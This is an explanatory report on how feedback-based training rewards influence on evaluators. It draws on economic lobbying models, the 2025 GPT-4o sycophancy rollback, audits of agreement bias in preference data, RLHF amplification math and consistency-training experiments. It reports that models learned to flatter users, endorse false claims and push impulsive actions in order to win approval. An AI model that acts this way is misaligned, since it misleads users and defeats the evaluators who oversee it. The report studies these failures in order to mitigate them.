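# The information cost of suppressing influence in feedback-based training

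## What influence on an evaluator is, and what shielding against it removes

In feedback-based training, people, or other models standing in for them, judge a language model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers use feedback to teach it to do so because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and say which they prefer.

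Whoever or whatever does the judging is the evaluator: a paid rater with a page of instructions, a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, or a language model that a developer has set up as a judge. In a common arrangement the evaluator reads a user's message and two answers to it and picks the better one. Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers often fit a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of such choices. The reward model gives every answer a number, r, and the usual way of fitting it (statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model) ties those numbers to the choices as follows:

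P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning, while a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes answers to new messages, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored higher, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some variants skip the reward model and train on the choices directly, and others have a judge score each answer as the model produces it. All of them have a reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to raise.

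This procedure accounts for the user's actual benefit only through the evaluator's judgment. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with an opinion in the user's message, r rises with agreement, and the formula has no separate term for the reason behind a choice. Influence here means anything that changes the evaluator's score without making the answer better for the user, which can include a confident tone or the user's insistence on being right.

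Shielding an evaluator from whatever sways it can also deprive it of useful information, because a confident tone sometimes reflects good grounds for confidence and a user's message often contains facts that nobody else has. Economists studied a very similar problem inside firms in the 1980s.

### Lobbying inside the firm

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts wanted to know why one enormous firm does not do everything that many small firms do, when its head office could seemingly leave each division alone and step in only where that helps. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), they assume that the information a firm needs for a decision is directly available only to members who have a personal stake in that decision. Those members can slant what they develop and report. As a result, the firm makes worse decisions, and its people spend time on persuasion that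 they could have spent on production.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, assume that firms ignore lobbying wherever they can, but often a firm cannot credibly promise to do so. For example, a firm that wants hard work would like to promise the next senior post to its most productive worker. Once the post falls vacant, however, the firm does better to appoint whoever has the most suitable training and credentials. Workers foresee this and shift effort from their current jobs to polishing their credentials. An honest and intelligent boss does not solve the problem, because the polishing is worthwhile when the boss uses the available information sensibly.

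Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, puts the idea into a small model. A principal has to choose a decision d that matches an unknown state of the world s, for instance the right budget for a project. The agent would always like the decision to be higher than s by some amount β. Neither of them knows s, but both will see a signal, σ = s + λ + ε, in which ε is random noise and λ is the agent's lobbying, which costs the agent effort. The principal guesses the amount of lobbying (call the guess λ̂), subtracts it from the signal, and averages the remainder with the prior expectation M:

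d = [H·M + h·(σ − λ̂)] / (H + h)

Here H is the precision of the principal's prior belief and h is the precision of the signal. In equilibrium, the principal correctly guesses how much the agent lobbies, so the lobbying fools nobody. The agent lobbies anyway, because if the principal expected no lobbying, the agent would gain by doing some. The agent lobbies up to the point where the marginal cost of lobbying equals 2β·h/(H + h). Lobbying therefore increases with the disagreement between the two parties and with the weight the principal puts on the signal. The principal puts weight on the signal because it is informative, but that weight also gives the agent a reason to distort it.

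Milgrom and Roberts (1988) describe three ways a firm can discourage lobbying. It can limit access to decision-makers, change its criteria to favour people who do well in productive work, or pay people to spend their effort properly. They show that an efficient firm turns to pay only as a last resort, after adjusting access and criteria. Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) adds that a firm should restrict discretion above all in decisions that greatly affect who gets what but matter very little to the organization as a whole. For example, allocating offices by a mechanical rule would sacrifice little and remove a large incentive to lobby.

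In other settings the restriction does more harm. The 1990 chapter lists three kinds of influence cost. The first is wasted effort and distorted reporting. The second is the poor decisions that follow when the centre has to rely on information it knows is slanted. For example, the US Congress depends on the armed services for the facts behind their own spending requests. The third is the losses caused by the countermeasures themselves: less qualified people in key posts, good investments forgone, and bad decisions that a firm makes because "communication has been restricted and available information is not used".

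In this report, influence cost means what is lost because training rewards influence, which includes worse scores and optimization directed at swaying the evaluator. Insulation means any measure that limits what can move the evaluator. Information cost means the accuracy the reward signal loses when insulation removes something relevant to the answer's value.

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, analyzes the extreme case, a closed-door policy under which no signal reaches the decision-maker. Lobbying stops because there is no signal to slant, and the decision-maker relies on the prior expectation. Powell finds this worthwhile when the excluded party would otherwise have lobbied hard, and when the decision-maker already knew a good deal. If the prior is vague, the policy can make the decision much worse. An intermediate policy could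 keep some lines of communication open.

*Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market* (Wulf, 2009) describes a related choice. Headquarters can draw on private signals that division managers can distort, or on public signals that are noisy but undistorted. Another defence is to hear from more interested parties instead of shutting them out, which Milgrom and Roberts considered in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). If the parties' interests conflict sharply enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge.

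### When lobbying is worth having

Most of this literature treats lobbying as waste to be limited. Laux (2005) defends it in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, and again in the 2008 version.

In Laux's model, a division manager proposes a project of unknown quality. The manager can try to learn the quality, but this takes effort the manager would rather avoid and does not always succeed. The manager likes running any project, though good ones bring more power and reputation. Headquarters sets a hurdle by announcing that it will approve the project only if the manager does a certain amount of advocacy, such as meetings, presentations and financial analyses. This advocacy is burdensome to the manager, and Laux assumes at first that it has no direct value to the firm.

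The hurdle is still useful. A manager who has learned the project's quality will fight for it only if the private benefit exceeds the hurdle, and this benefit rises with quality, so headquarters can infer something about the project from the decision to fight. The hurdle also affects whether the manager investigates the project's quality in the first place. A manager who faces no hurdle loses nothing by proposing projects blindly, while a very high hurdle leaves little reason to investigate because hardly any project would be worth fighting for. The incentive to investigate is strongest when the hurdle equals the average private benefit from a project.

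That level of the hurdle is usually not the one that makes best use of the information once the manager has it. To do that, the hurdle should be set exactly where projects begin to be profitable. Headquarters has to compromise, knowingly rejecting some good projects or accepting some bad ones in order to have a better-informed manager. Laux shows that the hurdle is still useful when the firm can also pay the manager. Without a hurdle, the firm has to pay the manager a reward for *not* proposing a project, since otherwise the manager would propose every project without examining it. Each unit of the hurdle can replace one unit of that reward.

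The hurdle screens projects because fighting for a good project is more rewarding than fighting for a bad one. Advocacy that was equally attractive for both would reveal nothing about their quality, so I would not read this as a general defence of persuasion, and Laux does not offer it as one. Powell raises a related possibility, that people must gather useful information in order to be credible, but a manager who lobbies more will choose to investigate more only if investigation makes further lobbying easier. That may well be true when both require mastery of the same complicated problem, but it need not be when a smooth manner is enough to persuade.

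### From the firm to the training run

In feedback-based training, the evaluator corresponds to head office and the score to its decision. The model's answer is like a manager's proposal because it is both what is being judged and a main source of evidence about itself. An answer that gives reasons and sounds sure of them offers the evaluator grounds, often good ones, for a high score. As in Gibbons's model, the more weight the evaluator gives to these features, the more training can raise the score by producing them without the substance. Laux's point also partly applies. If evaluators reward answers that make a good case, training may favour models that look things up and work through the problem, provided that a good case is easier to make for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

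The match fails in several places, though.

The first difference concerns intention. A manager who lobbies has an aim and weighs whether lobbying is worthwhile, but optimization can produce influence without doing either. If confident answers scored higher in the last round, training makes them more common in the next, whether or not the model represents the evaluator or its weaknesses. This removes a reassuring feature of Gibbons's economic model, in which the principal is not fooled because he correctly guesses the amount of lobbying and discounts it. A reward model contains only the discount that evaluators applied to the answers they saw, which typically came from an earlier version of the language model. Further training can then increase the amount of influence while the discount stays the same until the developer collects new judgments, so an evaluator used in training may be fooled.

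In the firm, the employee who has the information also has the motive to slant it. In training, influence can come from the answer or from the user's message, and the two call for different treatment. A user who insists on a mistaken belief can sway a rater towards answers that endorse it, and in systems that train on votes, the user may even be the evaluator. But users generally do not gain when a bad answer gets a high score, since they bear the consequences of the answer. They are also often the only source for facts about their own situation. And their preferences are part of what the decision is meant to serve, whereas in a firm they would count as the private interest that distorts it.

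Nobody pays a language model a wage, so developers can't use pay, the last of Milgrom and Roberts's instruments, or the contract in Laux's extension. A developer can subtract points for length or flattery, but that changes the decision criteria. This leaves roughly Milgrom and Roberts's other two instruments, access and criteria, which is why insulation takes up so much of the practical discussion.

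Developers can insulate an evaluator more easily than firms can insulate a decision-maker. Firms struggle to keep refusing input from people who might influence a decision, because at the last minute everyone would gain from hearing it. Powell lists the devices they use to keep refusing, including overfull schedules and decision-makers who follow the rules strictly. A developer only has to leave a piece of text out of what the evaluator receives. This mostly removes the commitment problem, but the evaluator still loses the information in that text.

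### One message, three kinds of shield

Suppose a user asks what to take for a sore back and adds, "I have kidney disease, I dislike strong drugs, and I'm sure ibuprofen is safe for me." The message contains a fact, a preference and a false claim. Ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and doctors generally advise people with kidney disease to avoid it.

One possible answer agrees that ibuprofen is fine and gives a dose. A second explains why ibuprofen is a bad idea here and suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen), a mild painkiller that pharmacies sell without prescription. A third also warns against ibuprofen, but recommends asking a doctor for an opioid. The kidney disease rules out the ibuprofen answer, and the dislike of strong drugs is a reason to prefer paracetamol to the opioid. The first answer should earn nothing for claiming that ibuprofen is safe, although a rater without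 medical training, or a judge model that leans towards agreement, may well give it credit.

Blinding withholds context from the evaluator, such as who the user is or what they believe. The bluntest form hides everything except the question about the sore back, so the false claim can't sway the evaluator. But the evaluator must then fall back on its prior, as Powell's manager does behind the closed door, and judge what suits a typical adult with back pain. For that person ibuprofen is often a reasonable suggestion and a paragraph about kidneys looks like padding, so blinding might itself cause the answer that agrees with the user to win.

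A narrower version hides only the words "I'm sure ibuprofen is safe for me" and keeps the rest. This is much better, but it still removes useful information. Although the false claim is not evidence about ibuprofen, it suggests that the user may be about to take some. An answer that recommends paracetamol and never mentions ibuprofen is adequate for somebody without that belief but rather dangerous for somebody with it. An evaluator who cannot see the belief cannot tell the two cases apart. Developers can also apply blinding to the training target, the answer that the model learns to reproduce, by generating it from a copy of the message without the claim. This can lose the same information.

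A rubric instead restricts scoring to a list of criteria fixed in advance. The evaluator may read the whole message but can award points only for what the list mentions. If the list for back-pain questions asks for a correct dose, common side effects and advice on when to see a doctor, neither the user's certainty nor the kidney disease can affect the score. In general, a rubric loses whatever its author did not foresee. A rubric written by an expert for this particular message would include the disease, and probably a penalty for endorsing the false claim, but each message would then require an expert's time. The preference seems to me the most likely to be left out, since it is easy to regard as a matter of taste.

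Redaction removes or statistically discounts features of the answer, such as length, style or stated confidence, before the evaluator scores it. It leaves the user's message unchanged, including the fact, the preference and the false claim. Because the false claim can still sway the evaluator, redaction is the wrong tool for that problem. It does protect against an answer that sounds authoritative while agreeing with the user, but it also puts an answer that corrects the user at a disadvantage. "Do not take ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen may not be ideal" differ chiefly in confidence, and the firm version is better for this user. A discount for length can similarly count against the sentences that explain the risk to the kidneys.

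The three forms correspond loosely to what economists recommend for firms. Blinding resembles limiting communication, a rubric resembles reducing discretion, and redaction is closest to making the channel less effective without closing it. Developers can combine the three forms, and the losses may then combine too.

### Testing a remedy on both kinds of input

We therefore learn little from a drop in the evaluator's response to misleading input alone, because an evaluator that responded to nothing would pass that test perfectly. We also need to measure how much the remedy weakens the response to useful input. A remedy is selective if it weakens the response to misleading input much more than the response to useful input.

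A test of a remedy needs both false claims and good evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that before any remedy, a model switches to a wrong answer in 40 of 100 conversations when the user pushes a false claim, and to the right answer in 80 of 100 when the user supplies good evidence. One remedy lowers these figures to 10 and 76, and another lowers them to 10 and 20. The second remedy removes most of the model's ability to take correction from a user who is right, but a test with only false claims cannot distinguish it from the first.

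The same comparison applies to evaluators. Adding "I'm sure ibuprofen is safe for me" to the back-pain message should hardly change the score gap between the answer that corrects the user and the answer that agrees. The gap should narrow considerably if the user writes instead that a kidney specialist has looked at recent test results and approved two days of ibuprofen. It should shrink or reverse if the message no longer mentions the kidney disease. A shield that keeps the gap the same in all of these cases removes the information along with the influence.

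Such comparisons need to keep the rest of the system fixed. Powell points out that firms with more internal disagreement will perform worse and find closed doors more attractive, so closed doors and poor performance occur together even where the closed door was the right choice. Comparing one developer's heavily insulated evaluator with another's open one could mislead in the same way. Switching the insulation on and off in a single system gives safer evidence.

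## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users' votes a new role in training, then withdrew the resulting model within days. The same update changed several other things, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the votes. But OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and users' complaints about a later model show the other side of the trade-off.

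The model was GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such a model on examples of ideal answers and then applies several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer training data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations.

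The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, trying to please users even when this did them no good. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made the shift larger, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run that left out only the votes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

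Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just used the same kind of votes as a reward, so a model that had learned to win them would do well on this test whether or not its answers had improved. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it.

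The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began replacing the whole update with the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It did not renounce training on user votes. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to put much more weight on long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

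### Complaints about a colder model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, without warning. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison relayed the point that this could be a sudden and unpleasant loss for people who already relied on the old model for life advice. Users complained in large numbers. Their complaints included coldness and, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025), shorter answers, slower responses and tighter limits on use.

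OpenAI gave way quickly. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying "Plus" subscribers could keep GPT-4o (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A week later the company announced a warmer GPT-5, with small touches such as "Good question" that it distinguished from flattery. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the announcement gave no figures. Altman added that the real solution was to let users customize the style. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that the change annoyed other people. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that "Great question!" had begun appearing in responses where it had not before.

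Since then, OpenAI has relied more on user settings. According to its *Model release notes*, it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, while a menu let users choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February. Quartz (2026) reported that users had petitioned to keep the model, and that some called it a best friend or a mirror of themselves because it often validated their choices.

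OpenAI released a later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* quotes the company's aim of more direct answers "while keeping the warmth and personality". Four weeks later OpenAI shipped a revision, which one of its research leads said improved on sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. OpenAI's more recent *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) leads instead with reliable facts and focused answers. The company's *ChatGPT release notes* from 22 September to 30 October 2026, which include the arrival of GPT-6 in ordinary chats, do not mention warmth or personality settings.

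If two answers contain the same advice and a user prefers the warmer one, that answer is better for that user, and a vote for it is accurate. Warmth becomes influence when it leads users to rate bad advice highly. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, so the votes are hard to use, but discarding them would also discard accurate information about what users prefer. Letting users set the model's warmth helps a little, because they no longer have to express that preference through votes.

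### What the votes contain

Besides tone, users also know better than an outside judge whether the code ran and whether the answer addressed their problem. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Without votes, a developer would have to learn of such failures from test sets written in advance. In April 2025, the test sets missed the problem that users helped reveal in a weekend.

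The usefulness of the votes depends on how often they reward unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, examines this in three datasets of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on two answers, usually from different models. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment, designed to capture diverse values, contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries.

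Agreeing with a user who is right is good service, so counting agreement alone would not help. The researchers built a grader, a language model that works in two steps. It first identifies the claims in the user's message and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based, or unverifiable because it concerns the user's own experience. In the same step, it records how open the user seems to correction and how much harm wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting would do.

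In the second step, the grader rates the answer's reaction to each claim on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). This agreeability score does not depend on whether the claim is right. A decision table then combines the score with the claim's validity label. An answer that fails to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and one that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

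In one of the paper's examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months while the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to open several accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. The complaint deserves sympathy, but the sycophantic answer also treats the plan as simply sharing what happened. The better answer is equally sympathetic, but distinguishes an honest review from fake ones and suggests reporting the landlord to the housing authorities.

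Three authors labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority label on 275. In the other 24, the grader marked inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so its absolute rates are probably too high. Two other models given the same task often labelled individual answers differently from the grader, but by all three models' labels, people preferred the more agreeable answers on average in each dataset.

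The main measure is the gap between the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, those shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the remaining comparisons were tied. The last two columns of the table show gaps calculated the same way for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback.

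| Dataset | Agreeability, all claims | Agreeability, valid factual claims | Agreeability, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Inappropriate agreement | Inappropriate pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement with valid factual claims more than with invalid moral ones, roughly as one would hope. The Chatbot Arena results are worrying because voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and their overall preference gap rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. But these voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a claim was invalid and the user seemed open to correction.

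The last two columns show roughly what discarding votes would lose. In 10.9% of Arena comparisons, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately, and in 8.8% only the rejected answer did. For inappropriate pushback, the figures were 2.2% and 6.3%. Dropping these votes would remove a weak incentive to agree with people who are wrong and a somewhat stronger incentive not to contradict people who are right. The two errors may not be equally harmful, so one cannot simply subtract one figure from the other. The harmful part of the signal is concentrated in certain kinds of claim, so a developer can give those comparisons less weight and keep the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this reweighting, along with more representative groups of annotators.

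The researchers have weaker evidence for changing who does the judging. The three datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as their voters, so the voters alone may not explain the contrast between +23.4 and −2.3. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, though this rests on only 375 comparisons. The researchers also audited the choices without training a model on them, so nobody has yet shown that reweighting these datasets produces a less sycophantic model.

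### How a small tilt grows

Even a net difference of two comparisons in a hundred can matter, because training can amplify small differences in its data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens to such a difference under RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the usual name for training against a reward model fitted to people's choices.

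They start from the ideal result of this training. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to some message, and r(y) the reward for that answer. If training maximizes reward with the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, the best possible new model gives the answer with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer's probability therefore grows or shrinks exponentially with its reward.

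Suppose that a user states something false and that the original model agrees 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives agreeing a reward advantage of 0.2. The trained model then agrees about 40% of the time with β at 5, about 65% with β at 10, and about 93% with β at 20. The raters' preference is the same in all three cases, and agreement rises because a higher β means stronger optimization for the reward.

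For an answer that either agrees or does not, Shapira and colleagues give the exact change in the probability of agreeing:

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The original probability of agreeing is p, while m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model almost always corrects the user, so the tilt tends to change that model's rate of agreement very little. Under weak optimization, the direction of the change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Stronger optimization gives extreme rewards more weight, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction.

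If the reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is appalling. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. A gap like those in the Meta audit is a count of wins, so we can't tell from it alone which way training would go.

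Shapira and colleagues therefore measured some rewards directly. They took factual questions from existing test sets and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to a first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the error had the higher average reward.

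They then tested whether this predicts behaviour, using a simple form of optimization in which a model writes several answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the substantial minority of prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

This arithmetic also fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. When a developer adds reward signals together, the average advantage that each gives to agreement adds up too. If the primary signal favours correction by 0.3 and the votes favour agreement by 0.5, giving the votes a weight of 0.4 leaves the total favouring correction by 0.1. At a weight of 0.8, the total favours agreement by 0.1, so further optimization pushes towards agreement. OpenAI has not published its real figures, but a moderate change in weights could produce a large change in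 behaviour. Likewise, a developer may be able to undo the damage by reducing the weight of the votes without removing them. However, a uniform reduction also discounts useful votes, such as a thumbs-down from somebody whose code didn't run.

Shapira and colleagues are less favourable to human judgment. They regard sycophancy as a feature of what people prefer and see their analysis as a reason to use feedback from explicit rules or other models. That would avoid the annotators' biases, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a model judge can also reward agreement if its rubric carelessly defines a value such as supportiveness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when people judge answers to their own messages, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour the answer that confirms it. ChatGPT users make this kind of judgment when they give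 a thumbs-up. The audit gives the conjecture mixed support. Arena's real users were the most inclined to reward agreement with invalid moral claims, but the overall gap was largest in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the role of users.

### A penalty for agreeing with falsehoods

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose keeps the learned reward and subtracts a penalty, λ, from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They choose λ so that training cannot make the model agree with false beliefs more often than the original model did:

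λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example above, λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage for agreeing and returns the model to agreeing 20% of the time. They prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the corrected one stays closest to the model ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the votes. Computing a separate penalty for every message would be impractical, so they also derive a version with a single penalty that limits agreement on average.

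By design, this remedy leaves the reward unchanged when the user is right, but it has limits. The condition only prevents an increase, so the original model's 20% remains. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The penalty also needs an automatic detector of agreement. Soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

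The detector is probably a smaller difficulty than knowing which beliefs are false. A developer needs that knowledge both to apply the penalty and to reweight votes by the validity of the user's claim. This is manageable for questions with a recorded answer, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that their scoring method does not extend to advice, taste or values where no reference is available. Much of what OpenAI regretted about GPT-4o was of that kind, since a user who is angry at a friend or about to act on impulse may not have said anything false.

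## Training a model to disregard what the user suggests

In consistency training, the developer adds a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B" to a question and trains the model to respond as it would have without the suggestion. The developer doesn't need to know whether B is right, because the training target comes from the model's own behaviour on the plain question. Blinding here applies only to the training target, since the model still reads the suggestion.

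Researchers call such a suggestion a cue, meaning text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. A cue can also be an earlier answer that the experimenter plants in the conversation, or a set of worked examples with wrong labels. Models often follow cues, and often don't mention them when they explain their answers.

### Four ways to cancel a cue

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four forms of consistency training on the same data.

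Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model first answers the plain question. Training then presents the same question with a cue and raises the probability of the earlier answer, by reducing

loss = −log P(earlier answer | question with cue)

Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often with the cue as without it.

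Activation consistency training (ACT) acts on the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. ACT compares the activations for the tokens after the cue with those the original model computed for the same tokens without the cue. Training reduces the squared distance between them, which is zero when the cue has no effect on these activations.

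Attention consistency training (AttCT) applies the same idea to attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. It penalizes any change the cue causes in how each head distributes attention over the question.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the trainer samples 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it. Each answer to the cued question earns

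reward = −(p_cue − p_plain) · (y − p_cue)

Here p_cue and p_plain are the shares of answers that give the cue's letter with and without the cue. The variable y is 1 if an answer gives that letter and 0 otherwise. If the letter appears in 70% of answers with the cue and 30% without it, an answer with that letter gets a reward of −0.12 and any other answer gets +0.28. Both rewards are zero when the two shares are equal.

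Each of these objectives is optimized when the cue has no effect, and none has a term for whether the cue is right. Suppose a model would wrongly answer A, and the user correctly suggests B. BCT trains the model to repeat A, ACT and AttCT restore the internal state that led to A, and RMCT pushes B back to its old frequency. In Gupta and colleagues' training set, the cue named the correct answer on 239 of 1,213 questions. The BCT target contradicted the cue on 144 of those 239 for one model and 114 for the other, so these examples taught the models to reject a correct suggestion.

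About 20% of the cues in this training set were correct, while a random suggestion on a four-option question would be right 25% of the time. The cues therefore carried practically no information, and even a model trained only to answer correctly would have learned to disregard them. Real users' suggestions are presumably more accurate than random ones.

### Right and wrong suggestions on the same question

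Gupta and colleagues trained two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion). The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and every training cue came before the question.

All four methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong cue of the kind used in training. Among test questions that the original models answered correctly on their own, such a cue had led Gemma to the wrong answer on 49% and Llama on 56%. After training, the rates were 9% to 26% for Gemma and 4% to 35% for Llama, depending on the method. The improvement was generally smaller for five kinds of cue that the training had not included. Although BCT trained the models to ignore mere opinions, it made both more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option. That rate rose from 74% to 82% for Gemma and from 51% to 74% for Llama.

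To find out what happened to correct suggestions, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training. They placed a cue ahead of the answer options, naming either the correct answer or another wrong option. The middle columns of the table show how often the model gave the cue's letter before and after training. The last two columns come from a separate comparison and show how much of the original tendency to follow wrong cues disappeared when the cue was at the start or end of the prompt.

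| Model and method | Follows a correct cue | Follows a wrong cue | Wrong-cue following removed, cue at start | Wrong-cue following removed, cue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
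| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The two drops never differed by more than 7 percentage points. The original models had followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell the two apart to begin with. Training did, however, remove the benefit of being told the right answer.

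Gupta and colleagues counted a method as selective if useful cues lost at most half as much influence as harmful ones. With results pooled over all positions in the prompt, useful cues lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as harmful ones in every case except Llama with BCT, where the ratio was higher because BCT barely reduced the influence of harmful cues.

The protection also depended heavily on the cue's position. ACT and AttCT removed over 90% of wrong-cue following when the cue came first, as it had in training, but less than 10% when it came last. RMCT on Llama stayed the most effective when the cue moved. Much of RMCT's apparent success on Gemma came from the model's tendency to answer D, since a model that usually answers D will seem to resist cues for other letters. When the researchers corrected for this tendency, the reduction in wrong-cue following with the cue last fell from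 38% to about 10%. A developer who tested only wrong cues in the trained position would have seen excellent results in nearly every row of the table.

Evidence from inside the models helps explain this. The same researchers had earlier identified a few attention heads that already carry cues to the answer after pretraining. After consistency training, they reset those heads to the values they take without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the mistakes that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training therefore seems to have weakened the signal these heads carry without giving the model a way to judge it.

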